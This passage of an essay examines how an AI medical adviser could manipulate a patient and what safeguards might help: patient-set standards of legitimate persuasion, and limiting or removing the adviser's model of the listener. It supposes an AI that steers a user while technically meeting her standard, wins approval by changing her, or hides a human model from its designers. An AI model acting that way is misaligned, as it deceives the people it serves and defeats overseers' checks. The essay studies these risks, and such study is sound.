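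Another suggestion was to ask which ways of changing their mind a person considers legitimate. People usually trust their future opinions, because they expect to learn things, but they don't trust the opinions they will have when drunk. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a more useful word here than "not manipulative", but said it stands for a complicated mixture of wishes without defining them precisely.

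The patient might tell the adviser, "Give me both figures, answer the question I actually asked, and say so if you think I'm making a mistake, but don't work on my feelings." This would rule out choosing "90% survive" because more patients accept when they hear it, avoiding the question about the surgeon, and repeating that her daughter will worry. Another patient might ask for reassurance and no numbers, and the adviser could respect that too. This approach doesn't require a definition of manipulation that suits everyone. But the patient is unlikely to think of every tactic in advance, and she might never have considered that the order of six true accounts could determine her choice.

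The main objection, raised in the debate about pink ponies, is that an AI could satisfy her standard while steering the person who applies it. The commenter who raised it said such an AI could keep its user from asking awkward questions, arrange for somebody else to do the asking, or commit in advance to behaving in a way that made the honest answer sound less worrying.

The other commenter replied that an AI that really wanted to respect the standard wouldn't look for ways around it. The objector doubted that current training methods would produce such an AI, because training on approval may also give a system some desire for approval itself. The pink ponies would then stand for a user's positive feedback, which an adviser can get by changing the user as well as by helping them.

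Standards can also change gradually without anyone breaking them. Byrnes worried about an AI that slowly shifts social norms, and the same worry applies to an AI that learns from people which interactions are good and bad. He was unsure how serious the problem would be, since the AI might notice the pattern and see it as bad.

Some of this risk would go away if the adviser didn't help set the standard. A nurse could ask the patient what standard she wants before the conversation, because an adviser could influence her answer by how it phrased the question. The patient should also be able to make her standard stricter at any time, but relax it only after a break from talking to the adviser. These precautions would suit a single decision about an operation. They would be much less useful to someone who talked to the same assistant every day for years, because a short break wouldn't undo the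 effect of those conversations on her judgement.

### Knowing less about the listener

All these rules let the adviser keep its detailed model of the patient and try to control how it uses that model. A more drastic approach is to stop it from having one. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users (a "genie") and can model minds only in ways its designers have approved. It could understand physical objects and technology extremely well while knowing little about people, so it would find it harder to manipulate its programmers. The restriction would also help prevent it from simulating a person in such detail that the simulation was itself conscious.

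In their 2019 essay "Thoughts on Human Models", Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave a different reason to avoid modelling people. They imagined an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. If the AI has no model of people, their approval of its design is good evidence that the design works. If it has one, it may have found a design that is better at winning their approval than at serving the city. For the same reason, the patient's approval of an adviser is weaker evidence when the adviser has a model of the patient.

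The restriction would be very hard to enforce. Arbital says that the designers would need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human or something that humans partly affect. Humans partly affect almost everything in a hospital. A model of a human could also escape notice, as it could when Soares's fictional AI represented its human reviewers as numbers in an abstract network. People could approve each new subject before the AI modelled it, but they couldn't keep up if it proposed one every second.

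Training might also recreate a model of humans that the designers had removed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers preventing the part of an AI that answers questions from reusing what another part knows about humans. It argues that this probably wouldn't help much, because the answering part could learn to simulate humans by itself. An adviser rewarded for patients' approval would be under similar pressure to learn what they approve of.

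A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that the idea is worth the trouble, and would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI that was safe until it started thinking about people, and thought such a flaw would be a sign of a deeper problem that would cause harm in another way. The objection about usefulness is particularly strong for an adviser, since a system that explains medical risks to its users needs a model of them more than a system that designs machines does.

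Removing the listener model would at least stop the adviser from choosing "90% survive" because this patient is likely to accept when she hears it. But it might say "90% survive" anyway, and she would still have an 82% chance of accepting. It might also say "She has been a surgeon for twenty years" without realising that the patient would misunderstand. It could prevent that misunderstanding only by luck or by following a general rule, such as always stating how many times the surgeon has done the operation.

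The knowledge that helps a speaker mislead someone also helps it warn them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. According to the paper, this should be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude, because it can look for places where the two differ. If the adviser lost its model of the patient, it could no longer warn her in this way.

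One compromise would be to let the adviser model patients in general but not this patient. It could still take into account that most people take "twenty years" to mean plenty of practice and that "90% survive" gets more acceptances than "10% die". That would be enough to prevent the most common misunderstandings. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added less than half a percentage point on average to how far AI systems moved people's opinions, so withholding it probably wouldn't make present systems much less persuasive. The restriction might matter more for an assistant that could learn from a year of someone's conversations how her reactions differ from other people's. It would also matter to a patient who misunderstands an explanation that nearly everyone else finds clear, because the adviser couldn't predict her misunderstanding and could correct it only if she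 said something that revealed it.
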